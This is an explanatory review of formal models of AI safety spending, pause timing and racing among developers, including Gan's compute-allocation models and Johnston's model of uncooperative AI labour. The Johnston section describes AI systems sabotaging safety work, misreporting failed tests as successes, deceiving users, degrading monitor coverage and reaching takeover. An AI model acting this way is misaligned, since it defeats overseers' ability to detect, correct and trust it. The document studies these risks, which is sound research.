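A regulator that wants more than 5% of compute in safety research has to take the extra from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers keeps capability on schedule but gives them less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research delays every later milestone, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level but also prolongs the state hazard and makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan compares the two options by the hazard each removes per unit of customer service lost.

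In the baseline, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during a full-speed takeoff, or about two months' worth. If customers bear the whole loss at a constant rate, this is enough to raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8%, leaving customers with 35.2%. Giving safety one more percentage point then has the following effects.

| Source of the next point | Hazard removed | Services lost (index units) | Hazard removed per unit lost |
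|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the compute it frees at the end | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the point from capability research removes 25% more hazard in either case and delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. The delay's effect on customers depends on whether they can use the chips freed when capability research ends. If they can use them all, their share rises from 45% to 95%, and each day of delay postpones that increase. If they can use no more than 45%, finishing earlier benefits them little.

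The two sources are equally good when customers get 63.5% of compute after the takeoff period. Gan values services by the square root of the compute behind them, so moving from 35.2% to a final share $i_c$ raises their value by $\sqrt{i_c/0.352}-1$. Capability research is the cheaper source if this gain is below 34.3%, and

$$i_c=0.352\times1.343^2\approx0.635$$

Above the threshold, the compute for safety should come from what the developer uses to serve customers, and below it, some should come from capability research too. The structure of the model implies that a threshold exists, but its position depends heavily on some of the inputs.

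| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---:|
| None (baseline) | 63.5% |
| Risk at full speed between 5% and 90% | 63.5% |
| Takeoff period of 9 or 36 months | 61% |
| Safety research a tenth as productive | 38% |
| Capability research normally gets 35% of compute | 47% |
| Capability research normally gets 65% of compute | 97% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 107% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% |
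| Services valued by the fourth root instead of the square root | 240% |

A threshold above 95% means that taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value, even if customers can use every freed chip. The level of risk doesn't affect this comparison because it multiplies the hazard removed by both sources equally. People who put the danger at 5% and at 75% could therefore agree on which source the compute should come from. But they would also have to agree on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, and Gan says he chose the square root he uses for this rather than estimating it.

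The model's recommendation reverses when capability research normally gets more than 64% of compute, and estimates for actual companies fall on both sides of that threshold. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, did not go to serving paying customers. OpenAI's research and development is estimated to have taken about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025. Under the model, Anthropic's 2026 figure would favour slowing capability research, the opposite of the baseline advice. However, that figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could still be below 64%.

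The timing of safety compute affects risk more than its source, at least with the baseline budget. A constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. A rule that changes the shares at twelve stages lowers it to 51% for the same loss of services. This rule puts more than a third of compute into safety at the start and returns to 5% by the middle of the capability scale, in month 15. Knowledge gained early protects the developer at every later stage. Customers also lose less from early cuts, because the developer has less compute to serve them with and its models are not yet very good.

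If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases it cuts the cumulative hazard by just under half, from 1.386 to 0.714 in the first and from 0.288 to 0.148 in the second. Cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point. The reduction depends on how productive safety research is. If the year's pause used to fit $\sigma$ had reduced the risk to 30% or 50% instead of 40%, the twelve-stage rule would leave a risk of 43% or 58%, respectively.

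The tendency to spend early, relative to what customers get, holds across a wider range of assumptions. Gan shows that safety productivity would have to rise more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period to reverse it. In the model, AI labour improves capability research tenfold, and the same improvement in safety research would be enough to reverse the tendency.

### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

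A regulator might want to promise that the hazard will never exceed some ceiling and that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents competition from a rival. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. (He models the competition itself in a companion paper.) His ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. At full speed the hazard passes this ceiling in month 13, which is when the safety margin described earlier runs out.

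Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the most capable system would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to reduce it 57-fold, which takes about 5.8 halvings:

$$\frac{2.82}{0.0492}\approx57,\qquad \log_2 57\approx5.8$$

With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them together take at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. It could therefore keep both promises in principle. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, even 30 months of doing nothing else would be too short:

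$$\frac{17.2}{30}\approx0.57$$

This limit applies to every rule. The developer may pause early or late, or slow down in any pattern, but it still has to acquire the knowledge, and it cannot do so faster than it would by using all its compute. This argument doesn't depend on the scenario's numbers. If a regulator cannot rule out that safety research is nearly useless, it cannot promise both a deadline and a hazard ceiling below the final system's unprotected hazard.

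Passing this test isn't enough, because a developer that spends all its compute on safety never builds the final system. Gan therefore looks for a plan that does both jobs. In his *learn-then-replay* policy, the developer first devotes all its compute to safety research while its capability stands still, and then follows the full-speed path exactly, only later. Growing compute makes the second phase cheap. If the developer starts $\tau$ months late, it needs only the share $x_0e^{-G\tau}$ to have as much research compute at each stage $u$ as it would have had at full speed with the share $x_0$:

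$$x_0e^{-G\tau}\,K(\tau+u)=x_0K(u)$$

Compute quadruples in a year. After a year's delay, a quarter of the old share provides the same amount of compute, so capability research needs one eighth of the total instead of one half. The developer can put the other seven eighths into safety.

If safety research is 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value, the year of learning adds 1.96 to the stock of knowledge and the 18 months of development add 2.78. The total of 4.74 is just enough for the last milestone. The 57-fold reduction corresponds to only 4.05, but a developer moving at full speed also faces step hazard and so needs one more halving. The probability of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with 75% in the fitted full-speed scenario. It would be 2% if safety research had its fitted productivity.

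Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years. They lose all the value from the first two years, because they get no service until month 30. The five-year loss is a smaller percentage because compute keeps growing, and at full speed customers receive more than 13 times as much value over five years as over the first two. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, customers get no service until month 48, and the five-year loss is 43%.

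The calculation also assumes that the developer's compute doubles five times during the 30 months when it has no customers. A company without revenue would need somebody else to pay for those chips. The model doesn't include money, and Gan lists the fixed growth of compute among its limitations. If growth slowed, the developer would need a larger share of its compute for capability research in the second phase, leaving less for safety.

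Stronger evidence about safety research means the promise requires giving up much less in services. If a regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value, it can let the developer learn for 7.5 months and then give 21% of compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. This reduces five-year services by 4.1% and leaves an 8% risk if productivity is exactly the fitted value.

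The following table shows how productive safety research has to be under other assumptions, as a multiple of each version's own fitted value. For values between the two figures, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor proved that none exists.

| Assumption | No policy works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Takeoff period of 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
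| Safety research becomes three times as productive as capability rises | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of the earliest safety knowledge still works on the final system | 0.49 | 1.07 |

The last row is the most worrying for the plan because, if methods developed on early systems only partly work on later ones, learning first requires safety research to be more productive than the fitted value. Lowering the full-speed risk to 25%, 10% or 5% leaves the baseline figures at 0.57 and 0.69 only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. At 25%, the ceiling is about 0.01 a month instead of 0.05.

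A ceiling on the hazard does little by itself to limit the total risk. A developer whose hazard stayed at 0.0492 for 30 months would face a 77% chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay is much safer because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

### When a pause helps most

To value a pause, Gan first imagines that the developer stops for a while and then continues exactly as it would have done, only with more safety knowledge. Each month of a short pause then reduces the cumulative hazard by

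$$v=mA-w$$

where $m$ is the knowledge gained in a month, $A$ is the total hazard that still lies ahead and $w$ is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the takeoff period, with safety research at its usual share, this is $0.086\times1.386-0.002\approx0.117$. Later the current model is more dangerous to keep running and less danger lies ahead, so a month's pause is worth less. From about month 16 it does more harm than good.

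An early pause is therefore best in the baseline. Carlsmith's case for waiting until AI systems can do much of the safety work corresponds to an $m$ that grows with capability. Gan tests this by letting safety research become three times as productive over the takeoff period. He also lets early knowledge lose value as systems improve, which is another reason to wait. The pause lasts 12 months and moves all capability-research compute into safety.

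| Growth in safety productivity | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Threefold | 100% | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| None | 50% | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Threefold | 50% | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

The best date moves by nine months, but choosing it well lowers the risk by only three percentage points. Whether knowledge carries over to later systems changes the risk by 12 to 16 points. With a 36-month takeoff period, the best start in the last row is month 26, and waiting until then lowers the risk by about six points. These results show that a moderate improvement in AI's usefulness for safety isn't enough by itself to justify waiting, at least if safety knowledge lasts. They don't refute the case for a later pause, because the threefold gain here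 is much smaller than the tenfold gain in the earlier examples.

A late pause also has to begin before the hazard exceeds the ceiling. In the last row's scenario, no 12-month pause keeps the hazard below 0.0492 throughout, because the developer returns to its usual 5% safety share afterwards. With a looser ceiling of 0.15, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 succeed. Earlier ones produce too little lasting knowledge, and later ones begin after the hazard has passed the ceiling.

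Economists who study growth and existential risk have reached different conclusions about timing. As Gan describes them, Charles Jones (2016) divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives, and Leopold Aschenbrenner divides scientists between consumption and safety technology. In both models, society shifts resources towards safety as it grows richer, if extra consumption loses value quickly enough. Gan's developer instead reduces safety compute over time relative to the compute it gives customers. This is because his regulator cares as much about a unit of service late in the period as early on, no hazard remains once takeoff is over, and a growing stock of compute doesn't speed up safety learning unless safety gets a larger percentage of it. Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) treat technology as a single quantity and study how fast it should advance.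 They find that faster progress can lower the total risk if standing still is dangerous. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence compares the safety gained by waiting with the danger of waiting, and allows a later pause to be worth more. Gan uses that idea in his version with rising productivity, and he adds the choice of where compute goes while development continues.

### Slowing down without learning

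If safety research produces no knowledge, a developer that permanently puts less compute into capability research increases the risk, because it spends more time at every dangerous level and still has to take all the same steps. Gan proves this for any constant cut in the research share, as long as there is some state hazard. In his scenario, under the same assumption, minimum compute shares for safety and customers delay development by a year and raise the risk by 5 percentage points. Making researchers use old models raises it by 17 points, because most of the resulting delay comes late, when the systems are most dangerous.

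An early 12-month pause would lower the risk by about 5 points even if nobody learned anything from it. The pause adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard while the developer waits with a fairly safe model. Compute has quadrupled by the end, so the developer then moves through the dangerous levels faster and avoids 0.20 of state hazard. This speed counts as a benefit here because step hazard depends only on the distance covered, but many people would regard it as a reason against pausing. If training systems in quick succession made each step more dangerous, as Gan acknowledges it might, the pause could raise the risk instead.

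He also compares versions of the four AI Futures Project options, adjusting each to delay development by at most a year. The table shows how many percentage points each version moves the probability of catastrophe from 75%.

| Assumption about safety research | Pause, all compute to customers | Minimum compute shares | Older models for research | Risk ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | −12 | −59 | −7 | −11 |
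| Half as productive | −8 | −35 | +6 | +21 |
| Three times as productive by the end | −13 | −63 | −19 | −65 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | −12 | −59 | −7 | +24 |

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk limit partly because constant shares slow development mostly at low levels of capability. It argues that time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and smarter AIs can help with alignment. In the baseline, the simulated ceiling does far worse than minimum shares, but it does slightly better than them if AI makes safety research three times as productive. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much AI will help with safety, which is also the unknown in the two-line model.

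The ceiling also performs poorly because of how the developer obeys it. In these simulations, the developer runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling in month 13, then slows down just enough to stay there, which leaves a 64.5% risk. Learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling with a 2% risk. A regulator who adopts a risk limit would therefore want companies to prepare well before they reach it.

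The last row of the table shows what happens when safety research also speeds up capability research. In Gan's model, this matters more than uncertainty about how productive safety research is. The regulator chooses constant shares before knowing which of 13 possible safety technologies is real. For the ten technologies where safety work does not advance capability, the chosen rule is never more than 0.3 percentage points worse than the best rule Gan considers for that technology. When safety work advances capability, not knowing this beforehand can make the result 5.9 points worse with the baseline budget, if customers can use all the freed compute. All these rules are constant, so a regulator that adjusted the shares as it learned might do better.

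Regulators would find it hard to tell the two kinds of research apart. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to be a mixture, and companies know far more about them than any outsider. It proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay for all of it but share the benefits with its competitors. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability, and raise it once the research seemed to be improving safety. Companies would also have to keep better records, since Anthropic's 6% figure for safety compute relies on best-effort labels, as Gan notes.

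## When part of the AI labour is uncooperative

In Gan's equations, every month of safety research adds to the developer's safety knowledge. The earlier model with two growth rates also counts all AI labour spent on safety as help. But AI systems might do this work badly or undermine it, which is the objection of differential sabotage. *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), a long blog post by David Johnston for the research group EleutherAI, drops the assumption that all AI labour helps. It models the AI workforce that builds later AI as one system with a cooperative and an uncooperative share, and describes how the shares change as the workforce grows. Johnston chose the structure and the main assumptions, and AI models did the derivations and wrote the code.

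The shares count tasks, so the same AI model can contribute to both. A model that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks adds 5% of its labour to the uncooperative share. Strictly, a task counts as uncooperative if thorough later audits would flag the AI's behaviour and that behaviour tends to pass itself on to successor systems. For instance, an AI that prepares training data might pass on its habit of reporting failed tests as successes.

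### Leakage, reproduction and repair

*Leakage* is the fraction of well-meant work, by humans or cooperative AI, that accidentally produces uncooperative systems. Johnston's central estimate is 6.2%. He models leakage in one direction only, because he assumes that carelessness rarely makes a system cooperative.

*Relative reproduction* measures how effectively uncooperative labour produces more of itself, compared with cooperative labour. The central value is 1, which means neither has an advantage.

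*Coverage* is the fraction of current uncooperative behaviour that the developer's monitors and audits can recognise. Johnston puts it at 50%. Humans and cooperative AI increase it by developing better methods. It falls as systems become more complex and harder to observe, and as uncooperative labour works against it.

The *fixing rate* is how fast developers fix the faults they have documented. At the central rate, they have fixed about 56% of documented faults at any given time. They have documented only half of the uncooperative behaviour, so their fixes cover about 28% of it.

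To write this as an equation, let $u$ be the uncooperative share of AI labour, $h$ the amount of human labour per unit of AI labour, $k$ the leakage, $r$ the relative reproduction and $z$ the fraction that fixes catch. With the same leakage for humans and AI, as in the central case, the uncooperative share changes according to

$$u'=\gamma\left(\frac{N_u}{N}-u\right),\qquad N_u=(1-z)\,\bigl[k(1-u+h)+ru\bigr]$$

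The square bracket adds up the two sources of uncooperative work, leakage and reproduction. Multiplying by $1-z$ removes what fixes catch, which leaves $N_u$, the new uncooperative labour. $N$ is all new AI labour:

$$N=1-u+h+ru-0.7\,z\,\bigl[k(1-u+h)+ru\bigr]$$

The last term accounts for the fact that some fixes discard work, such as a filter that blocks an output, while others make it cooperative, such as retraining a model. Johnston guesses that fixes discard 70% of the work they catch. The share $u$ therefore moves towards the uncooperative fraction of new labour, at a speed set by $\gamma$.

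### Growth as the clock

The dash in $u'$ stands for change per unit increase in the natural logarithm of total AI labour $A$, not change per month. Each doubling of AI labour is an increase of 0.69 units.

Johnston uses this clock to avoid predicting how fast AI labour will grow. Suppose the workforce produces new labour at the monthly rate $\Lambda AN$, of which $\Lambda AN_u$ is uncooperative. The factor $\Lambda$ contains everything that determines the speed of growth, such as computing power and money. The share then changes by $\Lambda(N_u-uN)$ a month, while the logarithm of $A$ rises by $\Lambda N$ a month. Dividing the first by the second gives

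$$\frac{\Lambda(N_u-uN)}{\Lambda N}=\frac{N_u}{N}-u$$

and $\Lambda$ cancels. The factor $\gamma$ would be 1 if developers never retired an AI system. Johnston sets it at 1.75 because they release a major new model about every six months, and he counts each release as replacing half of the old training pipeline's influence. A higher $\gamma$ brings the long-run share sooner but does not change it.

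If one developer doubles its AI labour every five months and another every ten, both have the same uncooperative share after four doublings, which take the first developer 20 months and the second 40. This holds only if everything in the model keeps pace with growth. The fixing rate may not, because Johnston measured it in calendar time. In five of Anthropic's model cards, the reports it publishes with its models, scores for known kinds of misbehaviour took about four months to halve. He divided an assumed doubling time of five months by this figure, which gave a rate of about 1.27 per unit of growth. If growth slowed to one doubling every ten months and the scores still took four months to halve, the rate would be about 2.5.

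Capability restraint therefore improves the outcome if it slows growth while monitoring and repair keep their old speed. Slowing everything equally only delays the same outcome.

### From 5% to 25%

Johnston starts the uncooperative share at 5%, based on two sources. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of a large sample of real user traffic. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs designed to tempt them into sabotage. Johnston settles on an observed rate of 2.5% and doubles it, because he assumes that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour. He sets leakage at the level that would keep the share roughly steady today, rather than measuring it separately.

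From this starting point, the share rises and settles at about 25%. The table below, calculated from the equations above and his central values, shows why. Amounts of work are per unit of existing AI labour.

| | At the start | In the long run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labour | 5 | 0 |
| Uncooperative work from leakage | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Uncooperative work from reproduction | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Fraction that fixes catch | 28% | 19% |
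| Uncooperative work that remains | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| All new AI labour | 5.92 | 0.96 |
| Uncooperative share of new labour | 5.1% | 25% |

At first, human labour outweighs AI labour by five to one, and most uncooperative work comes from human mistakes. But AI labour grows while human labour stays constant, so in the long run human labour hardly matters and reproduction supplies more than four fifths of the uncooperative work. This change would raise the share to about 16% even if coverage stayed at 50%. The rest of the increase comes from coverage falling to about 34%, because there is more uncooperative labour working against it and less cooperative labour improving it.

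The share rises slowly in the central case. If AI labour doubles every five months, it equals human labour after about a year. The share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years later, when there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour, and passes 20% more than five years after the two are equal.

The plateau is also fragile. In his companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI?*, Johnston says that making uncooperative labour 3–4% better at reproducing leads to a full takeover. Under the equations, if the uncooperative share reached 50%, about 49.2% of new AI labour would be uncooperative, so the share would fall back very slowly. Above the plateau, this gap is always less than one percentage point, and a slight reproductive advantage closes it.

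### What brings the share below 10%

Johnston treats any uncooperative share of AI labour above 10% as high-risk. He calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and his equations do not link it to a probability of catastrophe. The model also becomes unreliable at roughly this point, because he built it for a workforce that is overwhelmingly cooperative.

Any of the following changes, made alone, would bring the long-run share just under the line.

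| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from AI labour | About half the central estimate |
| Weaker relative reproduction | About 30% |
| More effective monitoring | About 3 times |
| Faster fixing | About 6 times |

Developers would need luck to get the first two, since Johnston mostly counts efforts to reduce them under monitoring and fixing. Faster fixing has a limit because developers can repair only what they have found, so even extremely fast repairs leave the share at about 8%.

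He concludes that the world underinvests in safety and suggests roughly tripling spending on it. This assumes that tripling spending also triples the effectiveness of monitoring. If effectiveness instead grows with the square root of spending, developers would need to spend nine times as much to triple it. He infers a relationship close to this when he compares his model with a published scenario of AI takeover.

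Changing the initial uncooperative share, or how careful human developers are, does not change the central plateau. The effect of monitoring methods halves each time AI labour doubles, unless someone keeps adding to them. An early pause for safety research, which works well in Gan's baseline, would therefore delay the rise here without lowering its final level.

### The spread of outcomes

To show how uncertain the central case is, Johnston drew seven of the inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible. In 35% of the simulations, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run. Most of the others failed much faster than the central case. Among simulations that ended above 20%, the median passed 20% about 1.4 years after AI labour equalled human labour. The fastest quarter did so within about five months, and the slowest quarter took more than three years.

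The 35% depends on the ranges he chose. He gave leakage an 18% chance of lying between 22% and 95%, to represent worlds where alignment is very hard. At his fixing rate, no run with leakage that high can stay below 10%, even if monitors see everything. Without these runs, about 43% of outcomes would be good.

Johnston also tested whether a developer could tell which kind of run it was in from the misbehaviour it observes, which is the true share multiplied by coverage. In the central case, the observed rate rises from 2.5% to about 8%, so falling coverage weakens the signal but doesn't remove it. Across the sampled runs, the chance of a good outcome is 35%. If the observed rate is at or below today's level when AI labour equals human labour, the chance is 60%, and if the rate is higher, the chance is 29%. When AI labour is five times human labour, the same test gives 79% and 22%.

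A low observed rate cannot show that a developer is safe. For every good run, there was a bad run whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good run's rate indefinitely. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on its automated audit. In Johnston's model this is mildly good news, but a run that later goes wrong could easily include such a result.

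### The test in published model cards

Johnston lists several predictions and finds support for one, which is that audits should find more misbehaviour in an unchanged AI model as auditing methods improve. Anthropic's model cards report several models' scores from Petri, an automated auditing tool, and successive cards use newer versions of it. When Johnston followed individual models from card to card, their scores for misaligned behaviour tended to rise.

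This is weak support for the model as a whole. Almost any account of improving audits predicts the same result, and the result doesn't test whether uncooperative labour reproduces. Johnston read the scores from bar charts, and they run from 1 to 10 instead of counting how often a model misbehaves. The AI judges also change from one system card to the next, so a newer judge might be harsher. A reader of the companion post argues that a rising count shows more true misbehaviour only if the rate of false alarms stays constant or somebody tracks it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that the evaluators for that card come largely from the same model family and may share its assumptions.

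A better test would follow the scores for longer. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so repeated audits of an old model, on the kinds of work it did at the time, should eventually stop finding more misbehaviour. Developers could use the level where the findings stop rising to estimate how much the model misbehaved, and compare it with the original audit to see how much people missed. If an early audit found misbehaviour in 2% of tasks and later ones levelled off at 6%, the early coverage was about a third. Johnston therefore recommends that developers keep old models, audits and records of the work the models did. However, the estimates would always arrive late.

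He also predicts that the observed rate will bend upwards as AI takes over more of the work, if developers put no more effort into monitoring and fixing. Testing this prediction would be more informative, especially if investigators also traced misbehaviour from one model to the next.

### Misbehaviour that does not reproduce

Johnston calibrates the model as if all misbehaviour were self-propagating, though he acknowledges that hardly any of it is today and says he expects this to change. His evidence covers much more than self-propagating misbehaviour. OpenAI counts fabricated citations and overconfident answers as deception. Lindner and colleagues attribute many of their cases to overeager models, and the sabotage rate fell close to zero when they made the scenarios more realistic and removed the nudges to misbehave.

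If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces, the long-run share is about 1.5% instead of 25%. The central result of 25% therefore depends on misbehaviour becoming self-propagating and remaining as common as present measurements suggest. Johnston says in the companion post that his predictions are "not at all robust" and that he puts little weight on them, mainly because he knows little about leakage and reproduction.

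### Rates that stay constant

The model keeps leakage, relative reproduction and the fixing rate constant during a run. In practice, leakage could rise if more capable systems pursue broader goals that conflict more often with cooperation. It could also jump, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one generation of AI systems turns against its developer quite suddenly. Johnston represents this as leakage of 90%. Monitoring and fixing would then both have to become 30 times as effective to hold the uncooperative share just above 10%. But a sudden jump would also be easier to notice, because coverage falls only after the new uncooperative labour has had time to reduce it.

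A constant rate of reproduction is especially hard to defend, because the uncooperative tasks that reproduce best will make up a growing share of the total. Suppose half of the uncooperative labour reproduces at 0.8 and half at 1.2, for an average of 1. After one generation, the half with the higher rate makes up 60% of the total and the average is 1.04. In the central case, an advantage of about this size is enough to cause a takeover. New leakage would dilute the effect somewhat. Johnston suggests dividing each kind of labour into five groups with different rates, but he has no data for setting those rates.

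Fluctuating rates also make good outcomes less likely, because a temporary advantage for uncooperative labour can do permanent damage, while a temporary disadvantage brings little lasting safety. When Johnston let leakage and reproduction vary by 20%, the proportion of good outcomes fell from 35% to 29%, or to 25% if extreme swings were more common. With 40% variation, the figures were 27% and 20% respectively.

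In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model where an advantage in reproduction might come from. Their AI systems share the same technology and can therefore fail together. If people restore the systems that have helped them and neglect the rest, natural selection can favour some helpfulness even though helping uses resources. The advantage disappears when people choose badly which systems to restore or when AI can restore itself. In Johnston's terms, relative reproduction would start below 1 and rise as AI became more independent.

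Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies systems that design their own successors while humans decide which ones receive computing power. A system's long-run success depends on how well its descendants design further successful descendants, so its immediate success can be misleading. Deception of human evaluators becomes more common if it raises a system's chance of being copied. Harris suggests allocating computing power based on objective tests instead of human judgement. Johnston's value of 1 rests on a weaker argument, that each side can copy whatever works for the other.

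He also assumes that fixes are never applied to cooperative work by mistake. Suppose 5% of tasks are uncooperative and monitors catch half of them, but also wrongly flag 2% of the cooperative ones. They flag 2.5% of all tasks correctly and 1.9% wrongly, so more than 40% of the alarms are false. In the model, a sixfold increase in fixing would only help, although it might ruin a lot of useful work.

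Finally, nobody in the model reacts to what happens. A developer that saw misbehaviour triple would probably move people and computing power to safety work, which could stop the rise. If a large share of the AI labour were uncooperative, it could also do something worse than avoiding detection, such as fighting the cooperative share.

### Effects on the two lines

In the earlier model with two growth rates, AI labour adds $aC$ points a month to the capability frontier and $bC$ points to the safety range. Johnston's model suggests that $b$ depends on how much of the labour is cooperative. As a rough way to connect the two, suppose that each unit of uncooperative labour undoes twice as much safety work as a cooperative unit achieves. Two is also Johnston's central value for how much more effective uncooperative labour is at reducing coverage than cooperative labour is at improving it. The net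 contribution to the safety range is then

$$b(1-u)C-2buC=b(1-3u)C$$

The next table uses the earlier values of $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.05$ and a starting margin of 10. All AI labour still contributes fully to capability research, and the uncooperative share stays constant.

| Uncooperative share | Net help with safety | Margin gone after |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.05 | 9.0 months |
| 5% | 0.0425 | 8.3 months |
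| 25% | 0.0125 | 6.4 months |
| 33% | 0 | 5.8 months |
| 50% | −0.025 | 5.0 months |

The developer assigns the same amount of AI labour to safety in every row. When up to a third of that labour is uncooperative, it is less useful, but the developer's margin still lasts longer than it would with no AI help on safety. Above a third, adding AI labour makes the margin shrink faster. The threshold would be one half if uncooperative labour undid only as much as the same amount of cooperative labour achieved.

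If 25% of the AI labour is uncooperative, the long-run permitted speed of capability research also falls from 50% of full speed to 12.5%. The share of computing power that a company uses for safety, such as Anthropic's 6%, cannot show which of these speeds applies to it.

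## What the single-developer assumption leaves out

The models described so far leave out rivals, but a rival can cause a catastrophe that harms even a developer whose AI labour is fully cooperative. They also represent a company as a single decision-maker who judges where the two lines are and acts on that judgement. Dropping either simplification changes some of the advice drawn from the models.

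### A race with a single decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=1$, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

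Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

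$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac1n\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster.

Teams behave differently when all capabilities are public. The leading team then takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with $\mu=2$.

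| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A better test of capability can only help a single developer, but in this race it can do harm, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. This result depends on each team choosing its precautions only once, so no team can use the information to respond to a rival's choices.

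### Three reasons to go faster

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies his single-developer takeoff model to three companies. Each company chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research and keeps 5% for safety. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If they survive, they compete for a prize worth half the industry's total value, and arriving a year earlier multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5.

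Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. With $N$ companies, a monthly discount rate $r$, a prize share $\pi$ and a sensitivity $\kappa$ of the odds to arrival dates, the answer is

$$r+(N-1)r+\kappa(N-1)\pi = 0.25\%+0.50\%+7.5\%\approx 8.3\%$$

The first term is *discounting*, since later profits are worth less. The second is the *hazard externality*, since each company counts only the danger to its own profits, which is a third of the damage its extra speed does to the industry. The third is the *contest* for the prize. A rule that sets the same research share for all three companies leaves only the first term, because delaying them all equally doesn't change any company's odds of winning the prize.

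| Reasons for speed | Research share | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discounting, externality and contest | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Discounting and contest | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Discounting and externality | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting alone (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the gap between 75% and 6% attributed to the contest depends on whether it is removed before or after the externality. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it second closes only 39%. The two reinforce each other because a company that counts a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same private gain from speed.

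The 7.5% is also a fitted value rather than a measurement. Gan chose the sensitivity that makes the companies put 50% of their compute into research, so the contest accounts for whatever speed the other two terms leave unexplained. If the companies thought the danger was smaller, a much weaker contest would be enough to make them race. With a 25% risk at full speed, the three terms add up to 1.7%, of which the contest contributes about one percentage point.

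If one company alone cuts its research share to the level the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Better safety research also reduces the risk less than it would with a single developer. Making it 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed, but they respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

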